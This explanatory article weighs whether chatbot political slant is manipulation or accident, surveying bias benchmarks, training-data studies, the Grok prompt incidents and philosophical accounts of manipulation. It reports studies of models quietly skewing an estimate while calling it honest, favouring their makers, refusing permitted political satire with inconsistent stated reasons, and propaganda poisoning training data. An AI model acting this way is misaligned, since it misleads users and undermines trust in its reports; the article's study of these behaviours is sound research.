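# Costs of misattributing chatbot bias as intentional manipulation or as harmless noise

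## What chatbot slant is and how it is explained

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now ask them about politics. Their answers to contested questions often favour one side. A chatbot that does this consistently has a slant, whatever the cause. A slant differs from noise, the random variation between answers, because it remains when many answers are averaged. Among observers who agree that a chatbot has a slant, some attribute it to manipulation and others to a harmless accident, and both explanations can be wrong.

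*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received the same critical request twice, once about Islam and once about Christianity. For Islam, GPT-5.5 first declined to write a "blanket attack" on any religion, then offered a narrower critique of blasphemy laws, theocratic government and extremist movements, with a reminder that Muslims differ widely. For Christianity, it wrote a long critique under ten headings, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to political authoritarianism, with a short concession near the end.

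An observer can conclude very little from this one pair. Phan and colleagues themselves describe such techniques as "individually defensible", and a user normally sees only one of the two answers. They therefore built 50 pairs of counterparts (such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights), put 20 differently worded requests about each, and had another model grade how far the paired answers diverged. All the leading models treated the pairs unevenly. The grade measures the size of the gap but not which side it favors, so establishing a slant also requires checking that the gaps run the same way. Even then, the cause remains unknown. The Center for AI Safety writes in a summary with the same title that AIs "manipulate their users", but the tests only compare answers and provide no evidence about intention.

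### How developers build a chatbot

Developers start by training a large language model on a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. The model learns to predict the next word, and the resulting base model can continue a text in the style of its training material. In post-training, the developers turn this into an assistant, using sample dialogues, ratings that rank one answer above another, and rules about safety and tone. Finally, the company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer.

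A slant can enter at any of these points. Most companies don't publish their training data, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sorted samples of the models' training documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. About 95% of the documents from the first stage of training were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. The highest ratio was in the sample dialogues for Olmo 3's post-training, although these contain less politics than the web text does.

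Developers also choose what text to leave out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an effort to filter Russian state propaganda from the TildeOpen model's data, a deliberate political choice that many people would accept.

The system prompt is the easiest place to intervene, since it can change a trained model's behavior without retraining. Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness before every request to Claude Opus 4.7. Its score for balanced tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its score for helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

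### Five explanations

The test itself may produce the slant. If so, the slant should shrink or even reverse when someone rewords the questions, reorders them or allows a different kind of answer. This happened in 2023 with a widely reported finding of liberal bias in ChatGPT. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that Colin Fraser found the answers mostly agreed with Republicans once the order of the questions about the average Democrat and the average Republican was swapped.

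A more recent Washington Post test, reprinted in Jewish World Review as *AI politically biased*, limited answers to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a replication in which that share fell to 62% without the word limit, to 34% without any of the Post's standing instructions, and to 15.8% without the questions about fringe positions. Under a stricter scoring that counted any preference for the left-leaning side, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed one. The Post's format therefore probably exaggerated a real slant.

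A bad test can also hide a slant. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 variants each of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the results, and a model that answered at random would score near the centre and look moderate. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT adapts its answers to the political views it infers from a user's instructions and stored memory, so two observers may get different answers, and a partisan's own history can skew the comparison.

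If instead the slant is real but unintended, it is a by-product of the training data, the human ratings or the safety rules. It should then already appear in the base model, be similar across companies that train on the same web, and persist even where the maker wants the opposite. Decent evidence supports this. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in the training documents with the models' stances on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model of Olmo 3, but it was not statistically significant for Pythia. A correlation over eight issues does not establish that the data cause the slant, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that it does.

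Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles. But in the Washington Post's test, with the same 30-word limit, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

Safety rules may also contribute. Developers train models hardest against bigotry, and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* offers the guess that this training spills over onto ordinary conservative positions without anyone having to intend it, because most of the bigotry that a model can easily recognise in web text comes from the far right and is often mixed with mainstream conservative material. A rule meant to protect a religious minority from abuse could likewise produce the pair of answers about Islam and Christianity.

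A company may want the slant. Evidence of this would be a change that follows a decision, such as answers that shift with an update, an instruction in the system prompt, or a lean towards the owner's views or interests. The clearest example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper tested successive versions and found that xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third of the answers moved left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), so this kind of instruction is imprecise even when a company wants a slant.

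In the same month, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this, although the search looked like the result of an order from company leadership. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Willison thought the model had most likely connected itself with xAI and xAI with Musk. The company then added a system prompt line, which Willison published, requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

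Some slants start outside the company altogether. If a government or a campaign is the source, the slant should be strongest in the languages and on the topics that this party floods with text. It should turn up in the models of several companies, and those models should be able to reproduce the party's phrases. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found this pattern for Chinese state media:

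- In an open Chinese-language training set, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with text that the state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.
- Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from such text between 3% and almost 10% of the time.
- After further training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a small open model answered more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons.
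- Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. The Chinese state meant its media to persuade readers, but Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on the models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". That could change, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders could deliberately plant text in training data through public discussion pages.

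The remaining explanation is goal-directed steering, in which the model itself shapes what users believe because doing so serves an aim it has. If its developers did not intend that aim, the model is misaligned. A model that steers in this way should answer the same question differently depending on how much is at stake for that aim, and its written reasoning may well leave the aim out.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing such evidence. The researchers asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and varied which company the user was considering investing in. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such favouritism, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another task, models estimated the number of spots on all living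 giraffes, and the user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often reworked the figure until it fell on the side that triggered the donation, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in their reasoning.

So a preference can shape an answer without being disclosed in it. This does not amount to an aim to influence users. Betley and colleagues infer the models' values largely from the behaviour those values are supposed to explain, and they warn of "mistaken attribution".

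The explanations can combine, and a single finding often fits several of them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not. Chance alone would very rarely produce the four positive results (p < 10⁻⁵). A company could have trained its models to protect its reputation, or produced the effect unintentionally, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. The model could also have formed a goal of protecting its maker. Finke and Casper say that their experiments do not reveal which of these happened.

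### False accusation and false dismissal

An observer who has to act anyway can make two errors. False accusation is treating a slant as deliberate when it is not. False dismissal is treating a slant as a harmless accident when it does harm, somebody intended it, or it is a sign of misalignment.

| True cause | Observer assumes "deliberate" | Observer assumes "harmless accident" |
| --- | --- | --- |
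| Fault of measurement | False accusation | Right about the chatbot; the test needs repair |
| By-product that does no damage | False accusation | Correct |
| By-product that does damage | False accusation | False dismissal |
| Company's design | Correct, if the observer means the company | False dismissal |
| Outside party's deliberate influence | Correct, if the observer means that party | False dismissal |
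| Aim of the model's own | Correct, if the observer means the model | False dismissal |

Chatbot slant can be an unintended by-product and still do damage, in which case both those who call it manipulation and those who call it harmless noise are wrong. A slant's origin and its effect are separate questions, so evidence that it is accidental is not evidence that it is harmless, or the reverse. If an answer about China derives from state media and misleads a reader, the harm to the reader is the same whether or not an engineer planned it.

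The word "deliberate" also leaves open whose intention is meant. Someone who says that ChatGPT manipulates its users may mean that OpenAI does so, that somebody fed the model slanted text, or that the model pursues an aim. These are different charges, and proving one may clear those accused in the others. For example, if a state has planted propaganda in the training data, the company may be a victim too.

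Politicians and aggrieved users are prone to falsely accusing AI labs of slanting chatbots on purpose, probably because a complaint is more persuasive when it blames someone than when it blames training data. Fox News reported critics' complaints that chatbots push left-leaning news sources and silence opposing views. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* rejects President Donald Trump's claim that AI labs are pushing radical leftism. Trump's Executive Order 14319 demands ideological neutrality of the models that federal agencies buy. Some users complain of the opposite bias. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 users accused Grok of a conservative bias, and they could at least point to a recent change in its system prompt.

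Companies have the opposite incentive, since calling slant an accident harms them less than admitting it was intended. Finke and Casper quote a DeepSeek statement that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from its application. In their experiment, Grok 4.3 was given a blog post about the searches for Musk's views and dismissed the episode as a "transient reasoning quirk".

Some researchers lean the same way for a better reason, having seen alarming results disappear when the wording changed. Their scepticism becomes false dismissal only when they conclude from a weak test that there is nothing to find. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* does not draw that conclusion. It accepts that ChatGPT may well express liberal views to its users, and objects only that the study it criticises gave little evidence of this.

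## When a slant counts as intentional, and whose intention it is

An accusation of manipulation normally makes three claims: that somebody had an aim, that the influence bypassed people's judgement, and that it was hidden from them. A slant alone establishes none of these. Philosophers disagree about how many of the three manipulation requires, and the answer determines whether an unintended slant can ever count as manipulation.

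### What manipulation requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation into three families. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, often because it stays hidden. Others call it trickery, as when Shakespeare's Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and groundless suspicion. Still others describe it as pressure short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential but rejects it.

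No definition of manipulation fits every case. Manipulation doesn't always require concealment, since people nag and guilt-trip others openly. This is less of a problem with chatbots, because a slanted answer involves no nagging or threats. If it manipulates, it does so because the user mistakes it for a balanced answer, and in that situation concealment and trickery are nearly the same.

The aim is harder to define. On a strict view, a manipulator must intend to lead the other person astray. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator want to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant gifts to inattentive relatives make them feel guilty. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel that way, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Michael Klenk considers manipulators negligent because they influence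 people without caring whether their method gives those people a reason to think or act as the manipulator wishes.

All three versions require that somebody wants something from the target. If a chatbot leans left because of its training text, and nobody at the company cares how its users vote, the slant doesn't meet even these relaxed conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a looser standard, on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from treating users manipulatively. That could cover some slants that are by-products of training, but it turns the charge of manipulation into a charge of negligence.

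AI researchers have tried to make the aim testable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation using four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would earn it more reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses this notion of intent to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation.

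### Company, outside party and model

A company can meet every condition, because its staff can want users to believe something, write that into the training rules or the system prompt, and keep quiet about it. They also leave records, so an investigator with access could discover the intention. Where the records are missing, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from other evidence, including the product's purpose and foreseeable effects. It concedes that foreseeable harm is closer to negligence than to intention.

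An outside party can also have an aim, and it can stay hidden without effort because users see only the chatbot's name. But the slant counts as intentional only if that aim concerns the chatbot's users. A ministry that plants articles for models to train on has such an aim, while a ministry that writes propaganda for newspaper readers does not, even if a model is later trained on it.

Whether a model can meet the conditions depends on what intent means for a machine. Carroll and colleagues stress that their definition doesn't commit them to a view on whether the system has a mind, and that it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. One proposal they review, by Henry Ashton, is modelled on criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

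An ordinary slanted answer about gun control does badly on this test. It meets the condition about alternatives, because the chatbot could have written something else. But the chatbot rarely learns whether the user's opinion changed, and nobody has shown what it would gain from such a change. Training on human ratings creates an incentive to win the raters' approval, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a model might do this by sounding authoritative when it is wrong. But the reward depends on what raters think of an answer, not on how users later vote, so training encourages a model to tell raters what they like to hear and gives it little incentive to change anyone's views.

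A better test would change the circumstances and check whether the model adapts. According to Carroll and colleagues, behaviour looks planned if a system changes it to keep or increase its influence over a person. The AI-bubble experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 was a partial version of this test. It varied what was at stake for the model's maker, but it did not show the model adjusting its methods to keep its influence over the user.

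### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to make pictures of white people. Gizmodo (2024) reported widespread outrage and Google's denial that it had wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group.

The denial came from Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, who gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, reasoning that users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

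So critics were right that Google had deliberately promoted diversity in the pictures, but those who said it had deliberately falsified history or set out to exclude white people were probably wrong. They assumed that whoever intends a measure also intends its results. Raghavan had an obvious interest in denying that intent, but his account is believable because the pictures of Black Nazi soldiers only embarrassed Google, and it stopped the tool from generating images of people within three weeks of launch.

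The notorious pictures are also poor examples of manipulation because everyone could see that something was wrong with them. When the tuning worked as planned, a user who asked for a football team and got a mixed one had little chance of knowing that Google had arranged this. If Google had wanted to change how people picture a football team, those unremarkable images would be the ones to worry about. Raghavan's stated purpose was to make the product suit users everywhere, and Google could choose what to put in pictures for that reason without trying to change what people believe.

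### Grok and "white genocide"

In Grok's case, somebody did want the chatbot to take up a political subject. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on X, Musk's social network, in replies to users who had not asked about it. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

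This leaves open whose intention it was. Newsday (2025) carried an Associated Press report that an xAI employee had made the change, but the company named nobody. Platformer noted that Musk often shares claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In February, someone had already instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Trump, and xAI blamed its staff for that as well, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025).

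Two unauthorised changes in about three months, both in line with the owner's views or interests, make it reasonable to doubt the company's story, but they don't disprove it. An employee hoping to please Musk would produce the same pattern as an order from above, and so would weak controls in a company where many people share Musk's politics. If an employee did act alone, the company did not intend the replies, but it was careless to leave the prompt open to a second change after a warning in February.

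SpaceDaily reported that when Grok was asked why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI". A chatbot can often repeat what its system prompt contains, so the reply was some evidence that an instruction existed. It didn't show that management had approved one, because Grok had no access to that information.

Whoever wrote the May instruction may not have intended its effect, either. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) after Grok's antisemitic posts that July that language models don't "precisely understand" their system prompts. The writer of the May instruction might have wanted a certain answer whenever South Africa came up, but Grok gave it in conversations about other things, which made the influence obvious. xAI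 responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts, and The Decoder reported that it had put them on GitHub, a public site for software code. Publishing the prompts makes it harder to hide another such instruction, but it doesn't reveal slants that come from training.

### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that Claude will write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles but declines to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The Board is a body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Associated Press opened a July 2026 report with this finding, and ABC News carried the report as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

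The Board sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions, in English and from an address in Australia. Five of the jurisdictions enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the time for the restrictive group and 14% for the permissive one. After the Board adjusted for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a wide margin of error (2.8 to 27).

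The effect did not extend to opinions on leaders, which models refused to give 41% of the time for both groups. It also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals of flyers and limericks rose from 16% to 59%, Llama 4 Maverick's rose from zero to 30%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused.

The Board states, "We cannot determine the cause". It lists several possible causes, including biases in the training data, interactions between methods for shaping a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. Anyone who cites the study as proof that AI companies obey foreign censors is claiming more than the Board does.

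The models' own explanations don't help much. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarch. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at times saying that it could not make one about "any other political leader". It then wrote all five against Trump and all five against King Charles, so the stated rule can't be the real one. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not a reliable account of why a model behaved as it did.

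Two other results favour an unplanned origin for at least part of the pattern. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, so local censorship law can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, against 7.5% for the other permissive countries. A model that has learned to treat everything near Chinese politics as delicate would behave this way. And when models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones. That looks like the result of training to keep users safe, though such warnings do little for users who live outside the restrictive country.

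The governments that enforce these laws do intend to silence critics, but that doesn't mean any of them tried to do so through chatbots. Waight and colleagues regard the influence of Chinese state media on models as unintentional so far. The Board calls the result "censorship-by-proxy", "whether intentional or not", which lets it describe what happens to users without accusing anyone in particular.

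### The "covert manipulation" benchmark

Phan and colleagues mainly call the uneven treatment of paired topics "covert political bias", but they also use stronger language. They write that models "covertly manipulate user opinion", and they call the pair of answers about Islam and Christianity an example of "covert political manipulation".

Their 50 pairs also include thinkers, newspapers and restaurants, and the 20 requests about each pair asked the model to describe or argue that the subject was good, bad, right or wrong. The researchers also drew up a list of 38 techniques in seven categories:

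- selecting information, for example by cherry-picking facts
- framing and emphasis, such as burying a point mid-paragraph
- loaded language, including scare quotes and uneven hedging
- assigning blame and credit, for instance with sentences that hide who did something
- choosing and labelling sources
- deflecting criticism, as in whataboutism
- double standards of proof

Two scores summarise the results, and higher is better on both. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model classifies the difference in rhetoric between the two answers in a pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the researchers average the ratings.

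| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

All seven commercial models score below 50% for tone, and a small open model that the researchers trained for consistency beat all of them on both scores. Among the commercial models, the highest and lowest tone scores both belong to models from xAI, so an observer can infer little about how evenly a model writes from the company that made it.

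The second score's name is misleading because the score averages individual answers, so a model that helps one side fully and the other not at all can score the same as one that half-helps both. Phan and colleagues also ran a separate public test that does compare the two sides. On that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 only 53%. So most of these models are imbalanced much more in how they write than in whether they will help.

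GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, but Phan and colleagues found that other leading models, used as judges, ranked the tested models in the same order. The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. Empathy and logic are not really opposites, and Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel differ in more than their customers' politics. When two subjects differ in fact, accurate answers about them will differ too, so part of the measured gap may not be slant.

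### Whether asymmetry is manipulation without proof of intent

The best argument for calling a slant manipulation is that users get a lopsided picture whether or not anyone planned it, and they can't correct for it after seeing only one answer of a pair. Phan and colleagues add that leading models' answers are often indistinguishable from those of a model told to look neutral while pushing partisan beliefs. When the answers are indistinguishable, readers get the same impression from either model.

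Requiring intent also creates a practical problem. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure intent in AI systems, or on how much of it should count. A definition that requires intent could exclude almost any system, and would give companies a strong reason not to look for it.

But the comparison with a secretly partisan model is at least as good an argument against the word. If a manipulator and an innocent chatbot produce the same text, readers can't tell from the text which one wrote it. The benchmark also involves no human readers, so it doesn't measure any effect on people's beliefs. The list of techniques, which draws on research into media bias, has a related weakness. Terms such as "cherry-picking" and "weaponized nuance" suggest that the writer knowingly left something out, but a judge model that applies them has only found a pattern in the wording.

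Dropping intent also makes the category too wide. Carroll and colleagues consider a definition that keeps covertness, harm and incentive but leaves out intent, and they object that it would count accidental harmful behaviour as manipulation. Their example doesn't exactly fit a consistent slant, which isn't random, but their concern still applies because almost any chatbot influences its users, and most of them don't know how it works.

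The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling an influence "manipulation" is normally a way of condemning it. A researcher may use the word in a technical sense that doesn't require a culprit, but when a senator or journalist repeats it, people will think they mean that somebody biased the chatbot on purpose, and will probably ask who.

The case against using the word "manipulation" is stronger, at least for what Phan and colleagues measured. "Uneven treatment" describes their finding completely and gives a company just as much reason to fix it. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a sensible way around the dispute, which is to identify the feature of the influence that prompted the charge and ask whether that feature is a problem. Here, users get a one-sided answer and can't tell, which is a problem whether or not anyone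 is manipulating them.

Calling a slant intentional could become more accurate over time. A company that has never measured its model's tone may not know that it is uneven. Once somebody has published the scores, the company does know, and if it leaves the slant in place because it likes the direction, it now intends the slant. If it leaves the slant in place because a fix would cost money, it is being careless towards users. An accuser would have to show which of the two it was.

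## Why a slant can be accidental without being random or harmless

An unintended error can still go in the same direction every time. A bathroom scale accidentally knocked out of adjustment adds two kilos to every weighing. Whether the two kilos matter depends on what people use the scale for.

### Noise and slant in numbers

Suppose a tester scores a chatbot's political answers from −1 (wholly conservative) to +1 (wholly liberal). The true average is 0.10, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 42% of the answers lean conservative, so someone who has read two or three of them can't tell that the chatbot has a liberal slant.

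With enough answers, the tester can. The standard error measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the true average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

0.5 / √400 = 0.5 / 20 = 0.025

With 400 independent answers, the slant of 0.10 is four standard errors from zero. A chatbot with no slant would produce a gap that large in fewer than one test in 10,000.

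This result depends on the answers being independent. Suppose the 400 answers come from only 20 questions, each asked 20 times, and the chatbot's average position varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is then √(0.3²/20 + 0.5²/400), or about 0.072, so a slant of 0.10 is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Asking the same 20 questions thousands more times would barely reduce this error, because almost all of it comes from the choice of questions.

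Repetition also can't remove an error that the test adds to every answer. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option on the Political Compass, "Strongly disagree", would score +4.36 every time on a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). They therefore reversed the order of the answers and of the letters or numbers that label them, so that such habits cancel out. They also separated the model's uncertainty about a fixed question from the changes caused by a new language, instruction or format. Repeating a fixed question averages out only the model's uncertainty. With these precautions, most of the eight models they tested still leaned left and libertarian on average.

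### How large the slant is

Paul Röttger and colleagues gave an early warning about forced-choice questionnaires in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). According to a summary by Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B often stayed neutral or refused when they had to choose from a list, but came across as more libertarian and right-leaning when they answered in their own words. A score from such a questionnaire may therefore reflect how a model answers multiple-choice questions and be a poor guide to what its users read.

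Gurgurov and colleagues have since varied the questionnaire much more, giving the Political Compass to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions. Larger models scored further towards the libertarian left, though answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often departed from this trend. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of size with the Wahl-O-Mat, a quiz that matches German voters with parties. Part of this trend may be an artefact. Debevc and colleagues point out that near-random answers score close to the centre, so a larger model may look more partisan simply because it answers more consistently.

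Other researchers used realistic requests instead of questionnaires. *IssueBench* (2025) uses millions of prompts asking for help with writing. The political scientist Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and two colleagues at Stanford asked the public to judge models' answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations in total.

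*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven, so the result is hard to attribute to Republican sensitivity. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Musk's xAI had the second strongest, also to the left. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

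Perception is an imperfect measure of slant, because an accurate answer can seem one-sided to someone who has the facts wrong. But the answers to many of the questions depended on values. A model from Alibaba, for example, called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. People who agree on every fact about executions can still notice that this answer leaves out the case for keeping them.

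The Washington Post's June 2026 test with the 30-word limit took its questions from this study. A reporter scored the answers by hand, and the newspaper asked each question five times to check for consistency (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers.

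In both tests, OpenAI's models were the most slanted and Google's the least, but the results for DeepSeek differed. DeepSeek had released new models between the tests. The methods also differed, since the Post counted which arguments appeared in answers limited to 30 words, while Westwood's participants judged longer answers as a whole. A ranking of companies therefore depends a good deal on the date and format of the test.

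To find out what users meet in practice, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, took political questions that people had put to ChatGPT in real conversations and gave them to five newer models. Three other models judged each answer, and the label that at least two of them chose counted. The results for 883 conversations were:

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
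| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

Most answers to ordinary political questions were neutral, and all six sets leaned liberal on balance. This slant is much smaller than the Post's 80% suggests, and probably closer to what users experience. But the judges agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also included some odd requests, such as 66 for alternative histories involving the Nazis. The judges classed 59.4% of Grok's answers to those as conservative, which helps explain why its overall lean looks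 so mild.

The size of the slant also depends on the comparison. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models landed between the two parties when asked to vote on bills as members of Congress, but all came out on the Democratic side when answering an opinion survey as voters, some further left than the average strong Democrat. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) conclude that a single left–right scale is not enough. In their audit, closed commercial models were markedly more progressive than open models on cultural questions.

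### Where an unplanned slant comes from

Ceron and colleagues found a close match between models' stances and their training documents, which suggests that a model can pick up a slant from the text it learns from. Comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it helps show how much post-training adds to the slant.

Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same opinion survey to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats in 2022 averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base models mostly scored near the centre. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats. Qwen had moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. Random answering doesn't explain the central scores, because these three base models mostly gave the same answers when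 the researchers swapped the order of the options. Mistral Nemo's base model always chose whichever option came first, so the researchers left it out.

Older models followed the same pattern. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The base version of Mixtral chose Biden 47 times and the post-trained version 100 times. Llama 3 70B chose him 85 times before post-training and 100 times after, while Qwen 1.5 chose him every time in both versions. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others in which base models leaned conservative on American survey questions and moved left after training on human ratings.

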